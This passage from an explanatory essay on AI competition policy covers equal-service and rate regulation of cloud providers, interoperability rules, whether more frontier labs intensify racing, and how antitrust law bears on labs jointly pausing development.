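**Equal service** lets a cloud company keep its lab but requires it to treat outside customers the same as the lab. The company would have to publish its prices and accept every customer, with few exceptions. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation because equal treatment is hard to police and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on. They would require equal service as well as separation, since a cloud company without a lab could still overcharge one customer or turn it away.

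Chipmakers could have the same duty while chips are scarce, but dividing chips in proportion to orders would encourage labs to inflate their orders. If Nvidia had a million chips and two labs each ordered a million, each would get 500,000. If one lab then tripled its order, it would get 750,000. A regulator would have to prevent inflated orders, perhaps by making customers pay in advance, but that would favour the richest labs.

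Under **rate regulation**, a regulator sets the price, usually high enough to cover costs and a reasonable return. Suppose a data centre with 300,000 chips cost $10 billion and loses $2 billion of its value each year for five years. Running it costs another $1 billion a year, and the regulator allows an 8% annual return, or $800 million. The company may then collect $3.8 billion a year, or about $1.45 per chip per hour. Regulators set rates this way for power lines that last 40 years, but nobody knows how long an AI chip stays useful. If the chips lasted three years instead of five, the company would need to charge about $1.95 per chip per hour. A price below the market rate would also make the queue for chips longer.

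**Interoperability** rules make it easier to switch suppliers. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans cloud companies from charging customers to move their data elsewhere. This should help ordinary businesses more than labs, which care about whether a rival cloud has enough chips.

Narechania and Sitaraman don't expect open-source software to replace such rules. In 2019 Amazon began selling a database service based on the open-source database MongoDB, and so profited from the work of MongoDB's developers. Cloud companies can similarly sell access to an open-weight model while promoting their own model alongside it.

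These measures would mostly help the labs' customers and the companies that build on their models, and would do less to increase the number of frontier labs. If high development costs do push the market towards natural monopoly, supplying the same models through more firms would cost more, but a regulator can still limit what the leading firms charge and whom they refuse to serve.

### Whether more competitors mean more racing

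If a policy did create more frontier labs, it might make AI development more dangerous. With each extra rival, a lab needs more confidence in every rival before it should slow down. In the game described earlier, a lab with four rivals needed about 84% confidence in each, and with nine it would need 93%.

Forethought answers that competition can also improve safety. Labs look for flaws in each other's models, as Amazon did with Fable 5, and publish safety research to appear responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can recognise them. Customers will notice if a model deletes their files, but weak security around its weights affects them only if someone steals the weights. Competition is therefore least likely to help with the rare, severe risks that people fear most from a race between labs.

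How hard labs race depends on the gaps between them as well as their number. Two labs a few weeks apart may race harder than six labs with one far ahead. Breaking up the leaders could add competitors and narrow the gaps, so the objection about racing is strong against that policy. It is much weaker against equal prices for cloud customers or easier switching between providers, which could help hundreds of companies that don't train frontier models. Governments can also set safety rules for every lab, so that none gains by neglecting safety.

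### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Competition law can also make it risky for labs to agree to slow development. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European law specifically covers agreements that limit technical development. If five labs agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would have fewer products to choose from and might pay more. The labs could face large fines, and American customers could sue for three times their losses.

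Good intentions may not be a defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a rule against engineers competing on price, which the engineers defended by arguing that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that they couldn't defend the rule by claiming that competition itself was harmful, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A lab that defended a joint pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

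In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case is a European precedent on agreements to hold back technology. A pause agreed by AI labs would differ in an important way, because the technology held back might endanger the public, whereas cleaner exhaust would have protected it. But that difference doesn't settle whether a pause would be legal. Under EU law, an agreement can be exempt if it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than it has to and leaves some competition. A pause by every leading lab might fail the last condition.

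Many kinds of cooperation carry much less legal risk. A lab can pause alone, and labs can usually share research on how to test models or jointly ask a government for stricter rules. Exchanging training schedules and release dates is riskier, because competitors could use that information to coordinate. Evaluators embedded in labs would raise this problem if they told each lab how fast the others were moving, though labs might need that information to trust an agreement.

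The antitrust risk of an agreement between labs to pause AI development is hard to measure because no court has ruled on one. Companies also have less official guidance since the US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. This uncertainty can deter labs that sincerely want a pause, and other labs can use it as a respectable reason not to negotiate.

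Governments can remove much of the antitrust risk. If a law orders every lab to stop training runs above a certain size, the labs don't need an agreement with each other. For a voluntary pause, the Defense Production Act lets the US government sponsor agreements between companies for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The attorney general has to find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. The defence covers only claims under US law, so labs that sell in Europe would still need the European Commission to accept the pause.
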